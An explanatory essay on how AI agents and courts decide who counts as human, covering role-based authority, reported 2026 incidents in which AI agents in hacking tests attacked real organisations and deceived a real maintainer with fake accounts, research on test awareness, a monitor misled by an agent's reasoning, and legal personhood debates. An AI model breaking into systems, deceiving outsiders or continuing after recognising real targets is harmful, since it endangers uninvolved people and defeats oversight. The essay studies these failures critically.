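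Matt Moynahan, head of the security company GetReal Security, doubts that businesses should rely on World at all. He objects that it checks one part of the body at one moment and that it grew by offering consumers cryptocurrency. World answers that its latest version lets users replace a compromised key or recover their account, and lets a company confirm that the same verified human is present throughout a session. These changes address his complaint about the single-moment check, but an employer would still need another way to verify a worker who cannot use the scanner.

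## Language-model agents: deciding whether the other party is a real person

A language model usually has only text by which to judge whether the other party is a person, while an employer can ask a remote worker to hold up a passport or look into a camera. Suppose a model answers support questions for a phone company and receives the message "I'm locked out and my mother is in hospital". A customer may have typed it, or her AI agent may have written it. It may also come from a script that sends the same line every hour to check that the service is running, or from researchers testing how the model treats people in distress.

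All four sources can produce identical words, so a model cannot identify the source from that message alone. A longer exchange gives it more evidence, and recent models are fairly good at picking out the human when shown one human and one machine transcript, unless the machine was told to adopt a persona. The software around the model also labels each piece of text, for example as coming from the business that runs the service or from the user. But a label shows only which channel the text came through, and text in the user's channel can come from a person, a program or a test.

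### Authority by role

Asimov's robots had to obey anyone they recognised as human, but the developers of current models base authority on a party's role in the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a "chain of command" to settle conflicts between them. OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from the developers who build products on the model, then those from users. Text in a web page, an attached file or the output of another program has no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in it as information. Messages from another company's AI agent will often arrive in this form.

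Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists three kinds of "principals", the parties whose instructions carry weight with Claude, the company's family of models: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models and the end users. A principal can be a human or an AI agent, because the role depends on a party's place in the conversation. When Claude directs other agents, it acts as their operator or user. It should be courteous to agents that are not its principals, but it need not do what they ask. If an agent relays a human's approval for something the agent has no authority to approve, Claude should treat the message only as a report that approval was given.

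When authority depends on role, the model doesn't have to decide whether the other party is human, which it could not do reliably. A blind man's agent can give the model instructions on his behalf. Being human does not entitle a stranger to give the model orders in an email it is reading. But anyone who takes over a user's account also gains that user's authority.

A role also determines only whom the model should obey. The owner of a website that an agent visits gives the agent no instructions, but the agent can still harm her. Whether it does may depend on whether it recognises her as a real person.

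### When to presume a human

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat a user's messages like those of a relatively trusted adult member of the public unless something suggests otherwise. In effect, Claude presumes that the user is a person without asking for evidence. OpenAI's first draft of the Model Spec, in 2024, had a more explicit setting, under which a model assumed that a human was reading in real time unless the developer switched the setting off. The setting mainly affected the form of the answer. A model could ask a human to clarify a request, but it had to give a program exactly the output requested.

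The threshold rule supports presuming a human when the model might hurt someone. If the model mistakes a script for a customer, it may offer needless sympathy or ask a question that nobody answers, which might count as 1 unit of harm. If it mistakes a suicidal customer for test data, the harm might be 1,000 units. With those values, it should treat the user as human whenever the probability is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The probability is higher than that in almost any chat service, but it may not be in an overnight job that sorts 50,000 product reviews into categories.

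Assuming that the other party is human is a good default when an agent is deciding whom to protect, but not when it is deciding whose approval to act on, because mistaking a program for a person is then the worse error. Suppose an agent is about to transfer a woman's savings, and a message arrives saying that she agrees. If acting on a message that a program made up would be 1,000 times as bad as asking her again, the agent should accept the message as her approval only if it is more than 99.9% likely to be hers. If the probability is 60%, the agent should write its reply as if she were reading it, but still refuse to move the money.

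### Real organisations in a supposed simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's computer. The model was told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but internet access was open because Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had misunderstood each other. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this led to a break-in. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that the review had missed.

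In July, Anthropic explained the break-ins by saying that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew the confident version of this claim. It said it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote about their situation. The models' written reasoning, which they produce between actions, gave four different pictures:

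| Model | How its reasoning described the targets | What the later investigation suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | It could recognise the evidence as real, and its stated certainty may not have been genuine |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped | It read the evidence in a way that let it carry on |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | It did not check whether it had permission |
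| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise, but never "simulated" | Anthropic has examined this case in less depth |

The reports therefore do not show that all the models believed their targets were simulated. Opus 4.7 plainly recognised a real company. The internal research model probably held the false belief for most of its run, since it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before wrongly concluding that it was not. Nobody has established whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote.

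An incident involving Mythos 5, a powerful model that Anthropic offers only to invited organisations, shows how far context can distort a judgement about what is real. Investigators showed each result that the model had received during the incident to a separate copy of it, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real, described 72% as simulated, and not addressed the question for the rest. Unlike the original, the copies had not been told that there was no internet access, and they had no earlier actions to justify.

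The investigators then restarted the model from just before it committed to a harmful step and changed the evidence it saw. When they strengthened the signs that the target was real, the share of runs in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of runs whether or not the signs were strengthened. It abandoned the step every time only when a line explicitly stated that the machine was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

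When the investigators interrupted Mythos 5 and asked how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5%. They asked why it was continuing, and it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. Either figure was high enough that it should have stopped. If attacking a real organisation is 1,000 times as bad as needlessly giving up a test, the model should stop whenever the probability is above about 0.1%. Mythos 5 also failed to follow a similar, sound rule that was already in Anthropic's constitution in January, which tells Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal and to consider what would be at stake if it were real.

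Opus 4.7 often acted against a target that it recognised as real. Asked at various points whether the target was a real operating company, it said yes in 89% of answers, but in 75% it also said that it had authorisation. Further evidence that the company was real only reduced the share of re-runs in which it acted against the company's website from 69% to 67%. A notice forbidding access reduced the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read data. An explicit prohibition in its instructions reduced the share to zero.

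The internal research model's decision to stop also seems less reassuring because it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs when the investigators re-ran it from the moment it recognised the company. In another version, they told it that it could stop without penalty if its environment had failed, and it always ended the task within four steps of finding that its original target had disappeared.

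These experiments are limited because Anthropic was studying its own models and relied heavily on other models to classify the answers. The re-runs also began from records that contained the earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

### The maintainer who was not part of the test

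In late July 2026, agents in another set of tests approached people who weren't involved. The *Incident Report* published in August by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the results do not show how often the public versions would behave this way.

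In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, where maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When another user warned that the code was malicious, one of the fake accounts posed as an independent reviewer and defended it. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

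AISI says the evidence so far is mixed and it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent, in its reasoning, thought it more likely that GitHub, which hosted the project, was "genuinely real". It still appears to have concluded that the developers it was writing to were part of the test.

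A model can thus recognise that a website is real and still be wrong about the people on it. The agent sees a maintainer only as a username, some comments and a record of past work, all of which a test designer can invent. Anthropic found the same combination of beliefs when it built simulated versions of the summer's tests. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In about three-quarters of those runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors. It did not describe both as real in any harmful run.

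Everything in those runs was simulated, so the model's conclusion was partly or wholly correct. Some of the messages it received may have read like machine writing because models had written them. The model's use of "they are only bots" as a reason to deceive them is still worrying, because it appears to have treated the real developers as part of a test in much the same way.

The maintainer faced the opposite uncertainty, since the accounts vouching for the code looked like people but were not. The maintainer did not need to know who was behind them, though, because the code was harmful whoever recommended it. Similarly, the agent could have left outsiders alone without knowing whether they were real, because nobody had given it permission to deceive them.

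### Telling a test from real use

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, including both tests and real conversations or tasks, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case 83% of the time. A simple human baseline reached 0.92, and guessing would give 0.5.

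Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. But AUC measures how well a model ranks conversations, and an agent has to decide whether each one is real. If a model mistook only 1% of real conversations for tests, and a service held 10 million real conversations a day, the model would treat 100,000 of them as tests. Most of those users might notice nothing, but one who had written about harming herself might get an answer meant for a tester.

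Training can push a model towards a dangerous mistake, which is treating a real person as simulated. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming a simulation when they are uncertain, because so many of their training tasks are simulated. This effect could be strong. Suppose 99 out of 100 training tasks are simulated, and a model sees evidence that is 20 times as common in real situations as in simulated ones. During training, the probability that the situation is real would still be only 20/(20 + 99), or about 17%. In a service where 99 out of 100 situations are real, the same evidence would make the probability more than 99.9%. A model that kept its expectations from training would still put it at about 17%, and would treat someone who was almost certainly real as simulated.

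The ability to recognise tests also makes their results harder to trust, because if a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, the test will overstate how safe it is. The recent incidents suggest that a model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. In Anthropic's simulated tests, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Even if these models would avoid harming real people, that would protect people only when the models recognised them as real, which Mythos 5 and the internal research model had already failed to do.

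Adding a second model as a supervisor may not correct the mistake. Anthropic used a monitor, a model that looks for reckless behaviour, to check the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to classify the activity as allowed. When the investigators removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

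Reminders help for a short time. A message telling Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task stopped it in 90% of re-runs when the message came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when there were three steps in between. Measures that do not depend on the model's judgement are more reliable. If the test environments had really been cut off from the internet, the models could have been wrong about who was real without reaching anyone. AISI now plans to limit internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

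### Moltbook: people posing as agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had to recognise machines rather than people. Humans were supposed only to read. Posts in which agents seemed to complain about their owners or discuss their own consciousness attracted wide attention, but people reportedly wrote some of the posts. The security company Wiz reported that the site had no way to check that an "agent" was a program, and that its roughly 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people.

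Here a false acceptance would be mistaking a human for a machine. Moltbook could set a puzzle that only software can solve in the time allowed, but a person could have a program solve it and then type the post himself. A personhood credential can work because a machine can't appear in person at an office, but a person who wants to pass as a machine can use a real machine whenever the site asks for proof.

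A post that a program wrote may still express its owner's idea. An owner can tell an agent to announce that it wants freedom, and the agent may do so in its own words. A signed record from the company that runs the model could confirm that the model produced the text, but readers who wanted to know what agents say unprompted would also need to see the owner's instructions.

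## Courts and statutes: natural persons, cyborgs and machines

Courts have seldom had to decide whether someone is human, because hardly anyone disputed that the people before them were. A court that does face the question can take months, hear experts and inspect a birth certificate, while a language model has to judge from a few lines of text.

Courts and legislatures already treat some non-humans, such as ships, towns and companies, as legal persons. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the dominant view among legal scholars, that a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties. On this view, almost anything could be one. On a rival view, the bundle theory, legal personhood is a cluster of separate rights and duties, so a legislature could, for example, make an AI system liable for damage without letting it vote or marry.

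A natural person is an individual human being, and lawmakers have mostly assumed that everyone knows what that is. US patent law has forbidden patents on a "human organism" since 2011 without defining one. When lawmakers and judges did argue about the words "human being", they usually disagreed about when a human life begins. In 1970 California's highest court held that killing a fetus was not murder, because the statute covered only the killing of a human being. The legislature responded by adding the words "or a fetus". Gervais finds such rules of little use for telling humans from machines, because they concern when a human life begins.

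The closest thing to a general definition of a human in US federal law is 1 U.S.C. 8, which Congress passed in 2002 and is still in force. In federal statutes, the words "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" include every infant of the species *Homo sapiens* who is born alive at any stage of development. Breathing, a heartbeat, a pulsing umbilical cord or a definite voluntary movement is enough to show life. A baby who will never speak or reason is therefore a person under federal law. But the section doesn't define everyone the words cover. It leaves open the status of a fetus and gives no rule for deciding whether an adult could stop being human.

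### The machine named as an inventor

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor on two US patent applications. The patent office refused them, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022).

The court's reasoning was mostly about the word "individual", which the Patent Act uses to define an inventor. The US Supreme Court had explained in 2012 that the word ordinarily means a human being. Holland & Knight (2022) report that the judges also relied on dictionaries and on their own earlier decision that corporations and sovereigns cannot be inventors. Giving DABUS legal personality would therefore not have been enough, since a company is a legal person but cannot be an inventor under patent law. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human Not AI* (2022) points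 out that the court did not need to examine the nature of invention or the rights of AI.

The 2012 case was about whether people could sue an organisation for torture, so the Supreme Court had to distinguish human beings from organisations and had no reason to ask how they differ from machines. The Federal Circuit applied the same ordinary meaning to DABUS, which was reasonable because Thaler did not claim that DABUS was human.

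The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023, so the ruling stands. An AI system cannot be an inventor under the current Patent Act, though Congress could change that. The judges expressly left open whether people can patent inventions they make with the help of AI. The case also did not involve an inventor with a brain implant. She would plainly be an individual, but a rival might argue that the idea came from the implant.

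Patent offices in Europe, Britain and China took the same position as the US court. In 2021, South Africa granted a patent that named DABUS, but its patent office does not check whether applications meet the legal conditions for a patent, so the grant is weak evidence of a different legal view.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also uses "natural persons" throughout without defining them. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure that natural persons who deal directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, another rule generally requires at least two natural persons to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An operator could not meet this requirement by having a second AI system check the first. The EU has postponed this rule, along with the other duties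 for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the earliest. The Act gives no test for a borderline human, and if a diner's AI agent talks to a restaurant's chatbot, it is unclear whether any natural person is dealing with the chatbot directly.

### State laws against AI personhood

Several US states have gone further and excluded machines by name. The table gives the position in 2026.

| State | Status | Main rule |
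|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" may not receive personhood |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | General definition of "person" for reading state statutes |
| Utah | Law since May 2024 | No government body may grant or recognise legal personhood in AI or ten other categories |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | "Person" does not include AI, software or any machine |
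| Oklahoma | Bill passed by the House, 94 to 2, in March 2026 | No personhood for AI |
| Ohio | Bill in a House committee in April 2026 | AI is non-sentient and cannot be a legal person |

Published counts of these laws can be unreliable. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) groups North Dakota with Idaho and Utah, but Liebman says North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from the bill before passing it. The same article, from late June, lists Tennessee's bill as pending, although FastDemocracy's *HB 849* records that the bill became law in April. LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no action on Oklahoma's bill after 21 April.

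Worries about AI were only part of the motive. The sponsor of Idaho's bill warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. A Washington state legislator introduced a similar bill three months after voters in one city gave a river legal rights. That bill and others in South Carolina and Missouri reuse Utah's list, which includes AI alongside weather, plants and astronomical objects.

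The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) chapter defines a human being as "a member of the species classified as Homo sapiens", and the bill before the South Carolina General Assembly (2025) uses the same words. Asimov's robots reached the same definition in *Robots and Empire*. Tennessee's bill originally defined a natural person as a living member of the species, but LegiList's *SB 837* shows that the Senate cut this and kept only the exclusion of machines from personhood, which leaves Tennessee courts with no new guidance on what a human is.

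None of these laws stops a company from being a legal person. Liebman cites an argument by Linda Halsey that Idaho's ban therefore conflicts with the legal status of AI-run companies. Software that made every decision for a company could in effect own property and sign contracts through it. Ohio's bill would partly close this route. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), it would bar AI systems from leading a business, as well as from marrying, owning property or bearing liability.

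Ohio's bill also declares that AI systems have no consciousness, which its purpose does not require. Companies are legal persons without being conscious, so a legislature can refuse AI personhood without taking a view on its inner life. An article in The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Such guesses are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to deny AI consciousness by law. The article proposes that these laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. It overstates its case in claiming that the laws close the question permanently, because a legislature can repeal them, but an expiry date would make legislators reconsider it.

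*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, asks how states can deny personhood to AI and grant it to embryos. It argues that if an embryo counts as a person because of what it may become, the same reasoning applies to AI systems that may come to resemble humans. Basing personhood on human origin avoids this inconsistency, since an embryo has human parents and an AI system does not. Whether human origin is enough to give an embryo the rights of a newborn is a separate dispute.

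### Gervais's test

Gervais imagines DABUS asking the court why it cannot be an inventor. He wants to give judges a better answer than "Because you are not human", which would prompt the same question again.

He considers several tests before proposing his own. Counting human DNA fails because someone whose whole brain had been replaced by a machine would still have human DNA in every living cell. Reason fails because people are often irrational, while machines beat them at many tasks that need reasoning. A test of what an entity can do becomes less useful as machines improve. He therefore asks what the entity is and how it thinks.

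His account of human thinking has two main parts, the body and morality. Hunger, heartbeat, tension and other sensations from inside the body influence thought, and reason and emotion work together. He takes much of this from the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Other researchers dispute her theory of emotion, though few would deny that the body affects thinking. Humans can also ask what they ought to do and give reasons for it, whereas he thinks a machine only behaves as its makers programmed it to.

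Under this test, a judge would first ask whether the act behind the case came from human thinking and control. If it did, she would not need to classify anything. If it came from a machine or a cyborg (a human with built-in devices), she would hear expert evidence on whether its thinking has the biological, moral and linguistic features of human thinking. Gervais would classify "a biological embodiment with the ability to be rational and moral" as human. An entity that failed the test might still receive some other legal status.

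The biological requirement is almost solely responsible for excluding machines. Gervais accepts that a machine might one day show something like moral independence, but he would still not call it human because it would have no living body. Also requiring reason and morality excludes no additional ordinary computers. It does exclude dogs and cows, which have living bodies, but a definition based on species would exclude them too, without setting any mental requirement for humans.

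Taken literally, the short form of the test would also accept a rational, moral creature from another planet. Gervais could exclude it by requiring a specifically human way of thinking, but judges would then need to know how much thinking can vary and still count as human.

He supports his focus on the brain with an example from contract law. If someone uses an anaesthetised woman's hand to sign a contract, she has not signed it. The example shows that whose act something was in law depends on the brain, but not that a working mind makes her a natural person, because she remains one under anaesthetic.

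### From an artificial leg to a robot body

The table applies three criteria to a person who acquires more and more artificial parts. Origin means having human parents and remaining the same living organism. Behaviour means acting and talking as people usually do.

| Change | Origin | Behaviour | Gervais's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial leg | Human | Human, unless the test expects a typical walk | Human |
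| Pacemaker | Human | Human | Human |
| Memory implant | Human | Human, though perfect recall may seem mechanical | Human |
| Brain replaced part by part | Human while the organism lives | Human if nothing changes outwardly | Unclear |
| Human brain in a robot body | Depends on whether a brain alone is the organism | Human in conversation | Not human |

The artificial leg and the pacemaker, two of the devices that made Clarke wonder whether there is a sharp line between humans and robots, are easy cases under any sensible version of these criteria. Gervais thinks replacing any single part other than the brain is unlikely to change someone's status. The same goes for a leg that lets its owner run faster than any other human, though a sports federation might exclude her from races.

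Gervais is just as confident about memory. If a chip let a woman recite the first 500,000 digits of π, a casino might refuse to let her play blackjack, but he says her status as a human would not be a close case. Judging by behaviour could be less reliable, since the Loebner judge who thought Cynthia Clay knew too much to be human might have made the same mistake about this woman.

Existing implants do much less than that. Surgeons have fitted more than a million cochlear implants, which turn sound into signals in the nerve of the inner ear. Well over 100,000 people have had electrodes placed deep in the brain, mostly to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Since 2025, American doctors have been able to use a version that adjusts its pulses to the patient's brain activity. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, reported in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Its chip reads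 signals from areas of the brain that plan movement, so that a paralysed person can control a computer.

Work on memory is at an earlier stage. In 2018 researchers at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California reported an experiment with epilepsy patients who already had temporary electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that helps to form memories. The team modelled the activity linked to successful remembering and stimulated the region in similar patterns, and scores on a memory task rose by about 35%. The device helped the brain store memories but stored none itself. Nobody has replaced a thinking part of a human brain with a machine, so the last two rows of the table remain hypothetical.

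Suppose surgeons replaced a man's brain in 100 operations, each time swapping 1% of it for a device that does the same job, and he felt and behaved the same after each one. Gervais raises the possibility of gradual replacement but reaches no conclusion about it. He suspects that humanness is a matter of degree, but a court would have to decide whether the man is a natural person. If the court required a brain that was at least half biological, he would be a natural person after the 50th operation but not after the 51st, even though that operation changed him no more than the others had.

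The statutes would not help much. Under the wording of Utah's statute, he remains a human being for as long as he belongs to the species. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", including learning, which might well cover the devices in his head. While the devices do a small part of his thinking, a court could say that he is a person and they are not. After the last operation, all his thinking would take place in devices that the bill declares non-sentient.

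The law on death already deals with a similar problem. Most US states treat people as dead when their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or when all functions of the entire brain have. After the hundredth operation, the man's original brain is gone, but devices perform its functions. Patients whose failing hearts were replaced with artificial ones counted as alive because their blood still circulated. By the same reasoning, the man would be alive, provided the devices do everything his brain did. An observer could check his behaviour but would find it much harder to establish that he still had experiences.

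Gervais most firmly denies human status to a brain in an artificial body. He thinks it would be the same individual but no longer human, because it would have lost its biology and the sensations of a living body. This goes too far if he means the brain itself, which is living human tissue and might remember its childhood and regret its mistakes. A severe injury to the spinal cord in the neck can remove most feeling below it, and nobody concludes that the patient is less human. Gervais could reply that some nerves bypass the spinal cord, so the patient keeps some of the sensation that the brain in a robot body has lost. But that is a difference of degree, and a robot body could have sensors to replace some of the missing signals.

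### People who do not think in the typical way

A test of human thinking can exclude people with no artificial parts. A man with a profound cognitive disability may never have used language or weighed reasons. He has a living body, but the test would reject him because, on a literal reading, he lacks "the ability to be rational and moral".

Gervais wants to avoid this result. He treats newborns, and people who have lost language through brain damage, as human in law, and he notes that someone in a coma remains a natural person with human rights. He explains that language should be a feature of humans as a category, which includes people who cannot use it. This covers the disabled man only if he already belongs to the category for some other reason. He belongs because his parents were human, so his origin makes him human and the test of thinking adds nothing.

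A court can use evidence about how a man thinks to find that he is unable to understand a particular contract, without doubting that he is a natural person. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in force since 2008 but never ratified by the United States, gives disabled people the right to recognition everywhere as persons before the law. It also commits states to helping them exercise their legal capacity, so a finding that someone needs help with a decision should not deprive him of that recognition.

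Under the simple rule of membership by birth, anyone born to human parents is a natural person, whatever their mind is like or becomes. The rule fits the federal definition of infants born alive, and officials can usually apply it by checking a record. Critics of speciesism, the practice of favouring one's own species, object that birth is no better a ground for rights than race. This objection has force against a rule that denies all rights to everyone else, but much less against one that guarantees rights to every human, because a legislature can still protect animals or machines on other grounds.

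Birth alone does not settle what happens after extensive replacement, so a court would also need a rule of continuity, under which a natural person remains one until death. The woman with the memory chip would then not have to pass a new test after surgery, and neither would the man after his hundredth operation, if the comparison with artificial hearts holds. A court could keep Gervais's test for entities that have neither human parents nor an earlier human life, so that the test could be used to grant a status but never to remove one.

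Continuity is hardest to apply when one patient becomes two. Suppose surgeons move Anna's brain into a robot and put a machine in her skull that runs her body and imitates her perfectly. The robot and her old body both claim her house. The old body has about 98% of her original tissue by weight, but the robot has her brain, including her memory of buying the house. On a strict reading of Gervais's test, neither is human, because the robot has no living body and the old body lacks human thinking, even though all of Anna's original tissue is still alive.

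A court could reasonably give the house to the patient with Anna's brain, who can keep her promises and recognise her children. It would still have to decide whether the other claimant is a new person or a corpse that a machine keeps moving. Utah's statute would not answer that question, because it forbids recognising artificial intelligence as a person but gives no rule for a living human body controlled by one.

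## Goals that refer to humanity: whose values and whose survival

A legislature can amend its definition of a natural person when surgeons or engineers produce a case nobody foresaw. But a powerful AI system with a lasting goal, such as carrying out humanity's wishes or keeping humanity alive, might not let anyone change that goal. What its designers meant by "humanity" would then have to work for people with artificial brains, engineered descendants and emulations, which are hypothetical computer copies of particular human brains that think as the originals did.

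A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian endangers that pedestrian, but a mistake in a goal that refers to humanity could affect everyone. A system that aimed to preserve *Homo sapiens* might forbid people to alter their bodies or their children's genes. One that aimed to preserve human minds might scan everyone's brain, run the copies and let the bodies die.

### What people would want if they knew more

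*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes a goal that refers to humanity. Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instruction, but he would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there. Yudkowsky calls what someone would want after corrections like this their extrapolated volition.

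He suggests that an AI should predict what humankind as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed further together. The AI would then act where those wishes agreed. Agreement would depend on how strong the wishes were as well as how many people held them, so a weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

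Yudkowsky presented the proposal as provisional and said he might scrap it within a year. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the reference site Arbital, describes it as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a machine of this kind.

### Whose wishes count

The AI would need to know whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky's hard cases include infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. Parents expect a six-month-old to become an adult, but the baby has no such plan. If an AI extrapolated only the baby's wishes, it might turn her into a vastly more capable infant instead of letting her grow up. This is one of Yudkowsky's reasons for combining everyone's wishes, so that her parents' hopes would also affect the result.

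The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a longer list in *Superintelligence* (2014), including embryos, people in a permanent vegetative state, the dead, people not yet born, animals, digital minds and extraterrestrials. He also asks whether, in patients whose brain hemispheres no longer communicate, each hemisphere should have its own weight.

Yudkowsky replies that the programmers don't have to settle such questions. They can start with the billions of humans who exist today and let the process decide, in its next round, whether to admit chimpanzees. Bostrom describes a similar option that starts with the adults alive when the AI is created. He adds that so few beings lie near the boundary that its exact position may make little difference. That is plausible for patients in a vegetative state. But children under 18 make up nearly 30% of the world's population, so a group of adults would leave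 out more than two billion people who are clearly human.

Humanity is unusually easy to identify now, because there are no emulations or engineered human species yet. A fixed starting date also prevents fraud by copying. If every running emulation counted as a member, the owner of one could make 8 billion copies, which would together hold about half of the total weight.

However, the original members would decide whether anyone else's wishes counted. Bostrom warns that if the AI acted only on broad agreement, an ungenerous minority could block protection for animals or digital minds. Arbital gives a more optimistic argument. A small group that strongly objected to hurting animals should be enough to prevent it, because few people would gain much from it once a superintelligent AI could supply whatever they needed. The outcome may depend on the measure, since banning cruelty prevents something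 and so, under Yudkowsky's rule, would need less agreement than giving wild animals a continent.

A small group of members can also have far too much influence under some rules for combining wishes. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepted an objection that Thomas Cederborg had made to a bargaining scheme of Bostrom's. In that scheme, members compare any deal with what would happen if a randomly chosen member became dictator. Suppose 1% of members sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Any other dictator would create a good future, worth 1 to the majority, an empty future is worth 0, and the hell is worth −100. The expected value of a random dictator to the majority is then

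0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The majority would be slightly better off giving the cruel 1% all resources in return for a promise to harm nobody. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a baseline.

The process could remove members as well as add them. Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He chooses not to prevent this with a built-in list of rights, because he expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. As a safeguard, the programmers could switch the AI off before it took irrevocable action. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it.

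If the process settles the boundary, the programmers don't have to define it. But whether each person is included then depends on how well the AI predicts people's improved wishes and on how generous those wishes are.

### Examples that fit more than one category

Programmers who want an AI's goal to refer to existing humans could give it examples, as engineers do for pedestrian detectors. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains why examples may fail to convey the category the programmers have in mind.

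In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine built this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because every real smile in the training data would fit the category "smile-shaped thing" as well as "smile on a happy human".

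He illustrates the problem with a story that may not be true and whose source he could not find. Researchers trained a neural network to distinguish photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. It then classified 100 new photographs correctly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

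Labelled examples alone do little to determine how other cases should be classified. A black-and-white picture of nine pixels can take 2⁹ = 512 forms, and there are 2⁵¹² ways to sort those forms into two classes. If someone labels 500 of the forms, the labels still allow 2¹² = 4,096 ways to classify the other 12. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ forms, so any practical set of examples leaves the classification of almost all of them undetermined. A program can generalise only because its design makes it favour some classifications over others, and it may not favour the one its users want.

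The same problem affects the word "human". Nearly everyone in a present-day set of examples has human parents, a living body, a biological brain and a characteristically human mind. A system could learn any one of these properties and classify almost everybody correctly. Nobody would notice which one it had learned until it met a case with some of these properties but not others, such as an emulation, which has no living body but might have a human mind.

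Yudkowsky argues that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine how to treat Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether doctors should keep her alive. Nobody at that time kept breathing for years with such an injury, so the people labelling the pictures would never have had to weigh the moral considerations her case raised.

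Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligent machine, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do, and tiny smiley faces would not fool them. Later developments partly support him. Language models learn from people's arguments, including those about Schiavo, brain death and computer copies of people, as well as from labelled examples. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported asking models millions of times to pick the odd one out of three everyday objects. The models grouped the objects much as people do, though not identically.

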